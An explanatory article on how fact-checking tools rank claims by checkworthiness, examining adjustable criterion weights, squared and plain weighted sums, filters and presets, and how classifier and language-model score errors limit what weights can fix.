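# Adjustable checkworthiness weights: fact-checkers' control over imperfect AI claim ranking

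## Why fact-checkers rank claims and what an automated score tells them

Fact-checking is the branch of journalism that tests public statements against evidence and publishes the findings. It began with political claims and now also covers rumours, hoaxes and conspiracy theories on social media. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) lists the steps as identifying claims, putting the important ones first, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict. Some organisations use software to help rank claims. The software gives each claim a score and lists them from highest to lowest, and some tools let fact-checkers adjust what goes into the score.

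Many statements never enter such a list. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga define a claim as a statement of a purported fact about the world, which excludes opinions such as "team X is the best team". A claim is verifiable if someone could check it, which rules out accounts of personal experience. A claim is check-worthy if it is verifiable and also worth the effort of checking. Check-worthiness is much harder to judge because it varies with the topic, the audience and the moment.

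### More claims than anyone can check

In July 2025 Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims and builds software for other fact-checkers, found an average of 240,437 checkable pieces of content a day. The figure comes from *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, an article that the journalism institute Poynter published the following month. Full Fact writes at most ten full fact-checks a day, though a dozen other organisations draw on the same pool. The charity's software discards more than 99 per cent of the items, including opinions, predictions and repeated claims, and people choose from the several dozen that remain.

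The software therefore does most of the selecting. If it ranks an important claim too low, the staff may never read it unless someone finds it without the software. At Full Fact, a team member still follows senior politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews, and a rota of colleagues searches newspapers, websites and social media (Full Fact, 2025).

Hassan, Arslan and colleagues estimate in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017) that a typical fact-checking article takes about a day to research and write. The workforce is not growing to meet the load. The Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a high of 464 in 2024. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3 per cent of organisations reported falling revenue and only 22.6 per cent called their finances sustainable. Meanwhile, AI-generated falsehoods now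 make up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

### The criteria and how they conflict

Checkworthiness is how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's limited time. A criterion is one aspect of checkworthiness, such as harm or verifiability, that a person or program scores separately. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2025) collects ten criteria from fact-checkers' accounts and earlier research. The table applies eight of them to an invented claim. Suppose a city has found lead in its old water pipes, and this message appears in three chat groups for parents: "Boil tap water for twenty minutes and the lead is gone, so it is safe for baby formula."

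| Criterion | Meaning | The boiled-water message |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Someone can check it against evidence | Yes |
| Likely false | It probably contains false information | Yes: boiling leaves the lead in the water |
| Harmful | It could hurt people or society | Yes, gravely, but only a few infants |
| Of public interest | The topic matters to the general public | Somewhat, in one city |
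| Spreading | It circulates widely | No: a few hundred people have seen it |
| Urgent | Damage will follow unless someone acts at once | Yes: parents are filling bottles today |
| Already checked | A fact-check of this or a similar claim exists | Yes, in another country two years ago |
| Risk of amplification | A fact-check could make more people aware of it | High, because so few have seen it |

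The other two criteria that Liu and colleagues list are the difficulty of checking a claim and the likelihood that people will believe it.

A team that cares most about harm would check the message this morning, while one that cares most about reach would pass over it. The second team could argue that an article read by fifty thousand people would introduce most of them to the rumour. The two teams could agree on every entry in the table and differ only on how much weight to give each one.

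Fact-checking organisations broadly agree on which factors to consider when prioritising claims. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* describes a survey of 70 organisations in which 93 per cent said they considered whether a claim might soon cause specific harm, 83 per cent its reach, 81 per cent the speaker's influence and 71 per cent whether they could feasibly check it. The percentages do not show how organisations weigh these factors when they conflict, for example when a potentially harmful claim has little reach. Full Fact says its own choices are "not an exact science" and involve difficult trade-offs.

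Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, gives reasons to doubt that reach can stand in for harm, even though a falsehood that more people see can hurt more people. In a study of 250 claims, he compared false claims that had caused harm with outwardly similar ones that had not. He then built a model around three questions: whether the claim would leave believers with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and the motive to act. For some harms, very few believers may be enough. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and one of them attacked the restaurant. But a consumer boycott needs thousands of participants before a large company notices.

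Full Fact considers whether its checks cover a wide range of sources and the whole political spectrum. A score for a single claim cannot measure this balance, because it depends on all the claims a team picks over a week or a month.

### What a score is

A score is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a claim meets a criterion. The model is often a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people how to sort new items into classes. ClaimBuster, the system that Hassan and colleagues built, shows the procedure in its simplest form. They paid students, professors and journalists to label sentences from American presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or factual and check-worthy. "Next Tuesday is Election day" is factual and unimportant; "He voted against the first Gulf War" is check-worthy. The classifier then learned which features of a sentence went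 with which label. Past-tense verbs and numbers turned out to be the most informative: 45 per cent of the check-worthy sentences contained a number, against 6 per cent of the non-factual ones. For a new sentence *x* the system calculates

score(*x*) = P(class = check-worthy | *x*),

the probability, given the sentence, that it belongs to the check-worthy class.

A score of 0.8 means that the model estimates an 80 per cent chance that the claim would be labelled "check-worthy", not that the claim matters twice as much as one with a score of 0.4. The estimate also depends on the model's input. ClaimBuster's classifier worked from the wording of a sentence, with no information on how far a claim had spread or whether anyone had already checked it. When it classed a sentence as check-worthy, the human label matched 72 per cent of the time.

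A single-score ranking sorts claims by one overall checkworthiness score. A multi-criteria ranking combines separate scores for several criteria. The boiled-water message, for example, might score 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for spread. A weight is the number a user sets, usually with a slider, to control how much a criterion counts. Liu and colleagues built a prototype with four such sliders. Its users can also add a custom criterion by describing it to a language model in ordinary language.

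ClaimBuster had a slider that set the minimum score at which the display highlighted a sentence. Moving it changed the number of highlighted sentences but not their order.

In a black-box ranking, users cannot see the criteria or cannot see how the software combines them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave its partner fact-checkers such a ranking. Liu and colleagues, drawing on an earlier report, write that it used several signals, including measures of popularity and users' reports of suspect posts, and that fact-checkers did not understand how it combined them.

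### From ClaimBuster to language models

During the 2016 American election campaign, ClaimBuster scored the candidates' sentences live from television captions and posted the top ones online. Its developers had a general notion of importance in mind. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova et al., 2018) points out that they did not try to copy any particular organisation's choices.

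Jaradat, Gencheva and colleagues (2018) trained ClaimRank on the sentences that nine outlets, including PolitiFact, CNN and *The Guardian*, had chosen to check in political debates. A user could paste in a text, sort its sentences by score, and then select one outlet whose choices the ranking would imitate. The researchers paid particular attention to the first 20 and first 50 places on the list because eight of the nine outlets had checked no more than 50 claims per debate.

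ClaimRank gave users an early, indirect form of control over the criteria. Users who preferred PolitiFact's judgement to CNN's could select it without knowing how the two differed. Past selections are also flawed training data. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, warn that organisations leave many worthwhile claims unchecked for lack of resources. A model that treats every unchecked sentence as unworthy therefore learns patterns that reflect staffing limits as well as editorial judgement.

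Since then, developers have moved to language models, which they either fine-tune (train further on labelled claims) or prompt with written instructions. Fine-tuned models consistently did better in the CheckThat! competitions, a yearly series of shared tests, according to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026). But *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) found that prompted versions of two large recent models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched human labels better on both test sets than a fine-tuned model that a fact-checking startup runs in production. The startup cannot afford to run a large model on every incoming claim.

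The prompt that Amatya and colleagues used shows how unclear a score's meaning can be. It describes grades of checkworthiness, from very high to none. The model must then give a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the statement is a check-worthy claim, but the next sentence ties that number to confidence that the statement is a claim at all. A reader who sees 0.6 cannot tell whether the claim is moderately important or whether it is important but the model is unsure about it.

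Amatya and colleagues found a cheap way to bring such numbers closer to human judgement. For each new claim their method finds the *k* most similar claims that people have already labelled 1 (check-worthy) or 0 (not), and calculates

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over those *k* claims.

Suppose the model gives a new claim a score of 0.8. It gave the three most similar labelled claims 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, but people had labelled them 0, 0 and 1. Its scores for those three were too high by 0.47 on average, and subtracting this from 0.8 gives a corrected score of 0.33. An organisation whose editorial standards shift could in principle relabel its examples without changing the model, but it would still have only one score per claim.

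The largest deployment with a published description also relies on an overall score, which Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) defines as the likelihood that a claim is worth a fact-checker's time. Full Fact's tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday and list the top claims by topic each morning. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use them. According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, the score reflects whether a claim affects many people, whether it is specific and measurable, and whether it is a prediction or a personal experience. Full Fact never uses the software to judge whether a claim is true. By contrast, RealTiCheck, the system described in Arya, Yenne and Kumar's *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026), searches the web for evidence on claims less than a day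 old, and both helps to sort them and gives a verdict.

### Seeing, changing, trusting and choosing better

Discussions of these tools often conflate seeing how a ranking is made, being able to change it, trusting it, and getting a better selection of claims from it. Nakov and colleagues, for instance, write that a checkworthiness score makes a system more transparent and lets fact-checkers prioritise. A score shows the order of the claims but doesn't explain it, and a user who can only sort by the score can't change the ranking.

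Transparency, control, trust and over-reliance do not always occur together. ClaimRank's users could change the ranking without seeing what drove it. A tool with a published formula and fixed weights would let users inspect the ranking but not adjust it. Users can trust a tool because they can inspect it, because they can adjust it, or out of habit, and they can trust it more than it deserves. The result is over-reliance, which means following an automated output when it is wrong.

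For a similar reason, users' satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that it helps them make better choices about what to check. In Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), 13 of 15 organisations said that the charity's tools sped up their work and made it easier to identify claims that needed checking. Saving time helps an understaffed newsroom, but the survey measured users' impressions, and an organisation could find claims faster without finding more important ones.

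Adjustable weights can give users two kinds of control. Perceived control is how far users feel that they determine what the tool does. Effective control is how far their actions bring the result closer to what they want, or to an independent standard such as the choices of experienced editors. For example, a fact-checker worried about the city's water might move the harm slider to its maximum. If the model has given the boiled-water message a high harm score, the message moves up the list. If the model has scored it 0.1 for harm because nothing in the wording sounds dangerous, the message drops below claims with higher harm scores. The list reorders in both cases, so she may feel equally in charge. The central question about adjustable weights is whether they give fact-checkers effective control over which claims reach the top, when the scores are often wrong, or whether they mainly add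 to perceived control and to trust in the tool.

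## How adjustable weights turn scores into a ranking

A program that ranks claims by several criteria has to combine each claim's scores into one number. It usually multiplies each score by the weight the user has set for that criterion and adds up the results. The prototype by Liu and colleagues has sliders for four criteria: verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of interest to the public. Another slider sets how much a claim's similarity to the search query counts, and each custom criterion has its own slider. Every slider runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.10.

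The order of the list depends on the scores, the weights and the formula that combines them. The sliders change only the weights.

### The weighted sum

If P₁, P₂ and so on are a claim's scores, and W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights, the plain version of the formula is

total = W₁P₁ + W₂P₂ + …

In this invented example, a model scores two claims on how verifiable and how harmful they are. Claim A, that a council spent £4,300 on road signs, scores 0.90 for verifiable and 0.10 for harmful. Claim B, that a clinic is turning away uninsured patients, scores 0.55 on both. With both weights at 1, A's total is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 and B's is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so B comes first. A moves ahead only if the user sets the harm weight below about 0.78 times the verifiability weight.

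In a sum, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. This also applies to the search query in the prototype, so a claim that has little to do with the query can still rank high if its other scores are high enough.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order. A user who thinks every criterion is important might move all the sliders from 0.10 to 1.00, but this would make every total ten times larger and leave the order unchanged. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) describes a general ranking tool that makes this easier to see. Its weights must add up to 1 and appear as percentages, so a larger share for one criterion means a smaller share for the others. The tool draws each total as a bar with one coloured segment per criterion. Claim A's bar would be almost all verifiability, while B's would be half verifiability and half harm.

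A weighted sum also needs a score for every criterion. If the harm classifier fails on a claim and the software enters a zero, the claim looks harmless. Gratzl and colleagues warn that giving items with missing scores the lowest score, or leaving them out, may be unacceptable for some tasks. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) uses a weighted sum of five scores to set priorities for reviewing the sources behind AI search answers. It assigns no priority if any score is missing, even one with a weight of zero.

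### The squared version

Liu and colleagues judged that the plain sum gave users too little leverage, because differences in the total came mainly from the model's scores. To make the sliders more responsive, they squared each weighted score before adding:

total = W₁²P₁² + W₂²P₂² + …

Their argument compares how fast a claim's total rises as the user moves one slider. In the plain version the rate is P, the claim's score on that criterion, wherever the slider stands. In the squared version the rate is 2WP², which grows as the weight grows. The squared version is therefore more sensitive when

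2WP² > P, which means W > 1/(2P).

Squaring raises sensitivity only if the weight is above 0.56 for a score of 0.90, or above 0.83 for a score of 0.60. For a score of 0.50, the weight would have to be above 1, which is beyond the slider's range, so squaring never raises sensitivity for scores of 0.50 or less, which count as a "no" from the classifier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that the function needs refinement. When the harm slider moves from 0.10 to 1.00, the total of a claim that scores 0.90 for harm rises by 0.81 in the plain version and 0.80 in the squared one. The total of a claim that scores 0.20 rises by 0.18 in the plain version but only 0.04 in the squared one.

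The derivation is about totals, but users see a ranking. Multiplying every plain total by ten would make it ten times as sensitive by this measure without changing the ranking. The ranking depends on how much each criterion counts relative to the others, and squaring has a large effect on that. If a user moves one slider to 1.00 and leaves another at its starting weight of 0.10, the first criterion counts 10 times as much as the second in the plain version. In the squared version, it counts 100 times as much, because 1.00² is 100 times 0.10².

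Suppose a user raises only the verifiability slider to 1.00. In the plain version, the largest possible gap in harm, 1 against 0, counts as much as the gap between verifiability scores of 0.70 and 0.60. In the squared version, it counts less than the gap between 0.61 and 0.60, so the list follows the slider she moved very closely and the criteria she left alone have almost no effect. The prototype also returns the sliders to 0.10 whenever a user creates a custom criterion. If she then raises only the new slider to 1.00, that criterion counts 100 times as much as each of the original four in the squared version.

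#### How squaring reorders the list

Squaring the scores has a separate effect, which appears even when nobody touches a slider. With both weights at 1, the two claims from the earlier example now come out as follows:

- Claim A: 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82
- Claim B: 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605

The plain sum put B first and the squared sum puts A first, with the same scores and the same slider positions. For B to overtake A in the squared version, the user's weights must satisfy

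0.2925 × W(harmful)² > 0.5075 × W(verifiable)²,

which means that the harm weight must be more than about 1.32 times the verifiability weight. Since no slider goes above 1, a user who has both at the maximum must lower verifiability to below 0.76.

Work on a ranking method called TOPSIS helps to explain the reversal. TOPSIS compares each option with an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) describes each option by two quantities, whatever the number of criteria: the weighted mean of its scores and their weighted standard deviation, which measures how uneven they are. For two criteria with weights of 1, the squared total equals

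2 × (mean² + standard deviation²).

Claim A's scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Claim B's scores have a higher mean, 0.55, but a standard deviation of zero. The squared formula ranks A above B because it favours claims with uneven scores. A fact-checker who wants claims that are both checkable and harmful may prefer a formula that favours even scores.

Adding a third claim makes the problem worse. Claim C is an inflammatory opinion that scores 0.10 for verifiable and 0.85 for harmful. In the plain version, B ranks first when the harm weight is between 0.78 and 1.5 times the verifiability weight. In the squared version, B outranks A only if the harm weight is at least 1.32 times the verifiability weight, and outranks C only if the harm weight is at most 0.83 times the verifiability weight. These conditions can't both hold, so no slider setting puts B at the top.

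Liu and colleagues could have squared only the weights. The rate would then be 2WP, which exceeds the plain version's rate whenever the weight is above 0.5, whatever the score. An untouched slider would still lose most of its influence, but B would stay ahead of A at equal weights.

LineUp lets users either add up weighted scores or take the highest score in a group. Taking the highest score ranks A first and B last of the three. If users apply a non-linear conversion such as a logarithm to a criterion, the tool hatches the affected bars as a warning, because such conversions can greatly change the ranking. Liu and colleagues describe no such warning in their prototype.

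### What weights cannot repair

All these examples take the scores as correct. Suppose instead that the model wrongly gives the boiled-water message only 0.20 for harm. Call it claim D. Claim E is a football fan's complaint that a referee "murdered" his team by awarding nine penalties against it, and it gets 0.70 for harm because of the violent verb. Both score 0.70 for verifiable. In the plain version, D's total minus E's total is

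W(harmful) × (0.20 − 0.70) = −0.50 × W(harmful).

The difference is negative for every harm weight above zero, so D stays below E. Squaring the weight changes the difference to −0.45 × W(harmful)², which is also negative. Setting the harm weight to zero makes the two claims tie, but then the list ignores harm for every other claim. A negative weight would put D above E, but it would also push claims that the model rightly scored as harmful towards the bottom.

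The same limit applies to any number of criteria. If one claim scores at least as high as another on all of them, no set of non-negative weights can rank the first below the second. *SkyLens* (2017) presents a tool for skyline analysis, a method that uses this relation and needs no weights. It finds the "skyline", the items that no other item equals or beats on every criterion. Skyline analysis spares users from finding good weights, but it depends just as heavily on the scores, so of claims D and E, it would show only E.

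A user can sometimes compensate for a wrong score by raising the weight of a different criterion. If D scored 0.90 for public interest and E scored 0.40, D would rank above E in the plain version once the public-interest weight exceeded the harm weight. But the user would be making harm count for less to promote a claim that matters because it is harmful, and every other claim with a high public-interest score would rise too.

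Adjusting weights can correct scoring errors that affect every claim in the same proportion. If the model gave every claim half the harm score it deserved, doubling the harm weight would restore the correct order in either version. Fact-checkers can also limit the damage from a criterion whose scores are unreliable throughout by lowering its weight. Liu and colleagues suggest this use when they write that weighting becomes valuable where the model's predictions and human judgement disagree, because fact-checkers can reduce the AI's influence. However, lowering the harm weight reduces the effect of both correct and mistaken harm scores, because the weight applies to the whole list and cannot be used to correct the model's score for a single claim.

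Users also have to notice the mistake. One fact-checker who tried the prototype asked for conflicts between criteria to be clearly visible, so that he could compare the model's predictions with his own judgement. LineUp's bars would help users see the mistake, since D's harm segment would be conspicuously short, but they would still have no slider to fix it.

### Other ways to control the list

The table shows how the five invented claims rank under different kinds of control. Their scores for verifiable and harmful, in that order, are 0.90 and 0.10 for A, 0.55 and 0.55 for B, 0.10 and 0.85 for C, 0.70 and 0.20 for D, and 0.70 and 0.70 for E. A careful editor would want claim D, the boiled-water message, at the top.

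| Control | Order, first to last |
|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal weights | E, B, A, C, D |
| Squared sum, equal weights | E, A, C, B, D |
| Hard filters: at least 0.50 on both criteria, then plain sum | E, B (A, C and D disappear) |
| Threshold: at least 0.50 for verifiable, then plain sum | E, B, A, D (C disappears) |
| Strict priority: verifiable first, harmful only to break ties | A, E, D, B, C |
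| Preset: harmful 1.00, verifiable 0.40, plain sum | E, C, B, D, A |
| Plain sum, after the user drags D to the top | D, E, B, A, C |
| Plain sum, after the user changes the harm scores of D to 0.90 and E to 0.10 | D, B, A, C, E |

#### Filters and thresholds

Liu and colleagues first built their prototype with hard filters, which removed a claim from the list if a classifier labeled it as not meeting a criterion. They later replaced the filters with weights, which keep every claim in the list and let each fact-checker personalize the ranking.

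A hard filter prevents a very high score on one criterion from making up for a very low score on another. Claim C is an opinion that nobody can check, so a verifiability filter removes it however alarming it sounds. The rule is also easy to understand. But users do not see what the filter has removed, and no slider setting can bring back claim D. Using several filters makes such losses more likely. If each filter wrongly rejects one deserving claim in five, and the errors are independent, two filters lose 36 per cent of the deserving claims and four lose 59 per cent.

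With a threshold, the user chooses the cut-off. LineUp shows the distribution of values as a histogram and lets users drag the minimum and maximum, so they can see roughly how many items they would exclude. A fact-checker could require a modest verifiability score and use weights for the other scores, lowering the cut-off if she worries about losing good claims. However, a threshold of 0.5 removes a claim that scores 0.49 and keeps one that scores 0.51, even though the difference may be meaningless.

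#### Strict priority order

With a strict priority order, the software sorts by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. The user decides only which criterion comes first, without choosing any numbers. *LineUp.js*, the current software version of LineUp, offers this kind of sorting alongside weighted sums and combinations such as the minimum and the median.

Model scores rarely tie exactly, so the next criterion may never affect the ranking. A claim with a verifiability score of 0.701 would rank above one with 0.700 even if the second were far more harmful. Sorting the scores into bands, such as high, medium and low, creates more ties and lets harm affect the order within each band, but it brings back the boundary problem. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of the fact-checkers they observed worked through the criteria in levels of this kind. Many treat verifiability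 as a precondition, and a threshold followed by weights would match their practice more closely than a sum in which harm can make up for a claim being uncheckable.

#### Presets and other help with choosing weights

A preset is a saved set of weights or priorities. Liu and colleagues recommend that future tools let fact-checkers set their priorities in advance and show how each listed claim meets them. An editor could set one preset for the whole newsroom, so that two people searching on the same morning would see the same order. *RankAxis* (2022) points out that many ranking tools assume users can put a number on how much each attribute matters. Presets partly address this objection, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Users may not see those numbers behind a label such as "Election", and they may keep using the preset after the news has changed.

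A tool can also show users when the exact weights matter. *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (2018) describes WeightLifter, which displays the range of possible weights and marks where the ranking is sensitive to changes. In the plain version, such a display would show claims A and B switching order when the harm weight is 0.78 times the verifiability weight. One fact-checker who tested Liu and colleagues' prototype noticed that some claims stayed near the top whichever criterion he favoured, and he wanted the tool to list those claims first.

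A claim can keep its rank across many weight settings even when that rank depends on a wrong score. Claim E, the football complaint, leads the plain ranking whenever the harm weight is between one-third and four times the verifiability weight. A user who tried a dozen settings would see it at the top nearly every time, and might take this as a good reason to check it.

*RankASco* (Schmid, Cibulski and colleagues, 2022) lets users decide how an attribute's values turn into scores before they set the weights. For example, a fact-checker could decide whether 10,000 shares should earn a claim 0.5 or 0.9 for spread. This lets users correct a badly chosen scale, but it does not help with claim D, because any rule that raised its harm score of 0.20 would also raise every other claim with the same score.

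#### Moving claims by hand

Dragging a claim to a new position is the most direct correction. The user can put D first without changing the order of the other claims or translating her judgement into a number. But she has to find D, which starts at the bottom of the list. The correction applies only to that claim, so another false remedy for lead in tap water would start just as low the next day. If the software re-sorts the list without saving the move, the correction is lost.

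Podium, which *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* also describes, learns weights from users' preferences among items, so people don't have to choose the weights themselves. The learned weights can also show users which attributes their preferences favor. But if a fact-checker places D above E, no non-negative weights can reproduce her order. The software must either ignore the correction or distort other parts of the ranking to fit it partially. *RankAxis* notes that weights obtained with Podium or WeightLifter do not guarantee a satisfactory ranking.

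#### Feedback that changes the scores

The remaining option is to correct the model's output. A user could mark D as harmful, and the software could use this label when it scores later claims. Amatya and colleagues' correction method shifts a score by the model's average error on similar labelled claims, and it would work for harm as well as for overall checkworthiness. Suppose the model gives a new claim about tap water a harm score of 0.20, the same as D's. The new claim's three nearest labelled neighbours are D, now labelled 1, and two harmless claims, labelled 0, that the model scored 0.10 each. The model's scores for those three were too low by 0.20 on average, so the new claim's harm score rises to 0.40.

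This is the only design in the comparison that applies a correction about one claim to similar claims. A single label has a modest effect, and users may not be able to tell why the next day's list looks different. People also tend to correct what they see, so if most of them read only the top of the list, they will lower many scores that are too high and rarely raise one that is too low.

Feedback can also be ambiguous. A fact-checker might move a claim down because the model overestimated its harm, or because her team covered the topic last week. If the software treats both as evidence about harm, it will learn to give lower harm scores to claims on a topic that is still dangerous. A tool can avoid this by offering an editable score beside each claim for correcting the model's mistakes, and separate sliders for setting the newsroom's priorities.

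## How often automated checkworthiness scores are wrong

Adjusting weights can improve a ranking only if the scores carry some correct information. In the prototype by Liu and colleagues, the scores for the four built-in criteria come from classifiers trained on 4,542 English tweets about COVID-19. Alam, Shaar and colleagues made this dataset, described in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), by collecting tweets from January 2020 to March 2021 that contained pandemic keywords and keeping those with the most likes and retweets. They did the same in Arabic, Bulgarian and Dutch, for a total of about 16,000 tweets.

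### The tweets and their labels

Annotators answered up to seven questions about each tweet. If a tweet contained no verifiable claim, they skipped the next four. The table shows the final labels for the English tweets, without the "not sure" answers.

| Question | Yes | No | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a verifiable factual claim? | 2,891 | 1,651 | 0.75 |
| Does it appear to contain false information? | 184 | 2,494 | 0.67 |
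| Is it of interest to the general public? | 2,778 | 105 | 0.64 |
| Does it appear harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | 637 | 2,233 | 0.66 |
| Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 620 | 2,271 | 0.70 |
| Is it harmful to society? | 405 | 4,135 | 0.40 |
| Should it get a government body's attention? | 644 | 3,892 | 0.69 |

Three annotators labelled each tweet independently, and a discussion with outside consolidators settled their disagreements. The last column compares each annotator's answers with the final label and averages the results. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

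kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alam and colleagues describe their scores as moderate to substantial. However, the annotators' own answers helped form the final labels, so comparing the annotators with one another would probably give lower scores.

Agreement was weakest on whether a tweet harms society. For one of the three annotators, kappa on that question was only 0.11. Yet the guidelines in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) class this question as objective.

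The guidelines also show that some labels mean less than their names suggest. Annotators answered the question about false information from their impressions, without checking the facts. For the question about professional fact-checkers, "no" includes claims worth checking that a non-expert could easily look up, such as one comparing the populations of China and Italy. Of the 2,271 "no" labels, 1,799 are of this kind. A model trained on these labels will give low scores to many claims that the annotators thought someone should check.

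### The classifiers in the prototype

Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each criterion on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the probability of a "yes" from the words in a tweet. The classifiers were right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Another classifier, trained on answers to the question about professional fact-checkers, supplied the overall score for a single-score version of the tool and was right 71 per cent of the time.

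These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels in the test. If half the labels were "yes", guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the test had the same mix as the dataset, a program that always answered "no" would match 79 per cent of the labels on professional checking, 78 per cent on harm and 93 per cent on apparent falsehood. Always answering "yes" would match 96 per cent on public interest. Such a program could not rank claims, because it would give them all the same score, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of a ranked list.

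The imbalance in the labels also left the classifiers with few examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues randomly discarded tweets with the more common label so that the classifiers would not favour it. If they used only tweets labelled "yes" or "no" and discarded until the two groups were equal, the public-interest classifier learned from about 70 tweets with each label.

### What 72 per cent accuracy means for a list

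Suppose a list contains 500 claims, of which 100 are harmful. This is close to the proportion in the tweet data. Suppose also that the harm classifier is right about 72 per cent of the harmful claims and 72 per cent of the harmless ones. With these assumed figures, the result is:

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Harmless | 112 | 288 | 400 |
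| Total | 184 | 316 | 500 |

Only 39 per cent of the flagged claims are harmful. Harmless claims are four times as common as harmful ones, so wrongly flagging 28 per cent of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 72 per cent of the harmful ones. The flags are still useful, because a fact-checker who reads the 184 flagged claims finds 72 harmful ones, compared with about 37 if she read 184 claims at random. To find the other 28 harmful claims, she would have to read the 316 that were not flagged.

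When a quality is rarer, a smaller share of the classifier's flags for it are correct. About 7 per cent of the English tweets with a definite label appeared false. If the same share of the 500 claims, or 35, were false and the classifier were equally accurate, it would flag about 25 false claims and 130 true ones, so only 16 per cent of its flags would be right.

When a user raises the harm weight, the 112 harmless claims rise along with the 72 harmful ones, and the 28 harmful claims the model missed tend to sink. The top of the list may be more accurate than these averages if the model scores harmful claims highest.

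Using several criteria creates more opportunities for error. If four classifiers are each right 72 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about only 27 per cent of claims. In a weighted sum, some of these errors cancel out, because a harm score that is too high may offset a verifiability score that is too low.

### Results from competitions and language models

The early CheckThat! results were poor. In 2018 teams had to rank the sentences of political debates and speeches, and Atanasova et al. report that the best systems reached a mean average precision of 0.18 in English and 0.15 in Arabic. Average precision is calculated by taking, for each check-worthy sentence in a ranking, the share of sentences up to that point that are check-worthy, and then averaging those shares. If a debate's only two check-worthy sentences ranked second and fifth, its average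 precision would be the mean of 1/2 and 2/5, or 0.45. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all the debates and speeches.

More recent tests mostly ask for a yes-or-no decision and report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are check-worthy, and recall is the share of check-worthy claims that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

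In the example of 500 claims, precision is 0.39 and recall is 0.72, which gives an F1 of 0.51.

*IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports one team's results in three languages. The competition has since turned to other tasks. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) cites that year's edition, whose title lists subjectivity, fact-checking, claim normalisation and retrieval. Amatya and colleagues, two of whom work at the fact-checking company Factiverse, tested newer language models on English statements from the 2024 competition and from the 2016 American presidential debates. *MultiCW* (2026) presents a multilingual test set with equal numbers of check-worthy and other claims.

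| Test and language | System | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckThat! 2024, Arabic | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (first place) | F1 | 0.569 |
| CheckThat! 2024, Dutch | Prompted GPT-4 (third place) | F1 | 0.718 |
| CheckThat! 2024, English | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (ninth place) | F1 | 0.753 |
| Statements from CheckThat! 2024, English | Prompted Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 | 0.761 |
| 2016 debates, English | Prompted GPT-5.2 | F1 | 0.685 |
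| *MultiCW*, several languages | Prompted Nemotron-4 340B | Accuracy | 79% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because their metrics and test sets differ. Amatya and colleagues' correction method, which adjusts a score using similar labelled claims, raised Claude Opus 4.6's F1 to about 0.84 on the competition statements and 0.72 on the debates. Both test sets were public before the developers finished training the models, so the training data may have included some of the labels.

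Performance also depends heavily on the prompt. In the *MultiCW* tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 73 to 65 per cent when the researchers told it to reason step by step, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 59 to 75 per cent. The smallest Llama models scored between 48 and 53 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

Two models with the same F1 can produce very different lists. Amatya and colleagues found that two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 both had an F1 of about 0.52 on the debates. The larger version flagged about 1,800 of the 2,740 statements and missed 72 of the 725 check-worthy ones. The smaller flagged about 1,450 and missed 163. A newsroom most worried about missing check-worthy statements would prefer the larger version, and one with little reading time might prefer the smaller.

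### Misread claims, changing news and disputed labels

A score can be wrong because the model misreads the claim, because current news differs from the training data, or because people disagree about the label, and the remedy depends on which of these caused the error.

#### Misread claims

The larger Gemma model gave a score of 0.10 to "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan", which annotators had labelled check-worthy. It gave 0.80 to a vague remark about mental health and the police, which they had not labelled check-worthy. A person who spots such a mistake can edit the score or move the claim, but cannot fix it by adjusting the weights.

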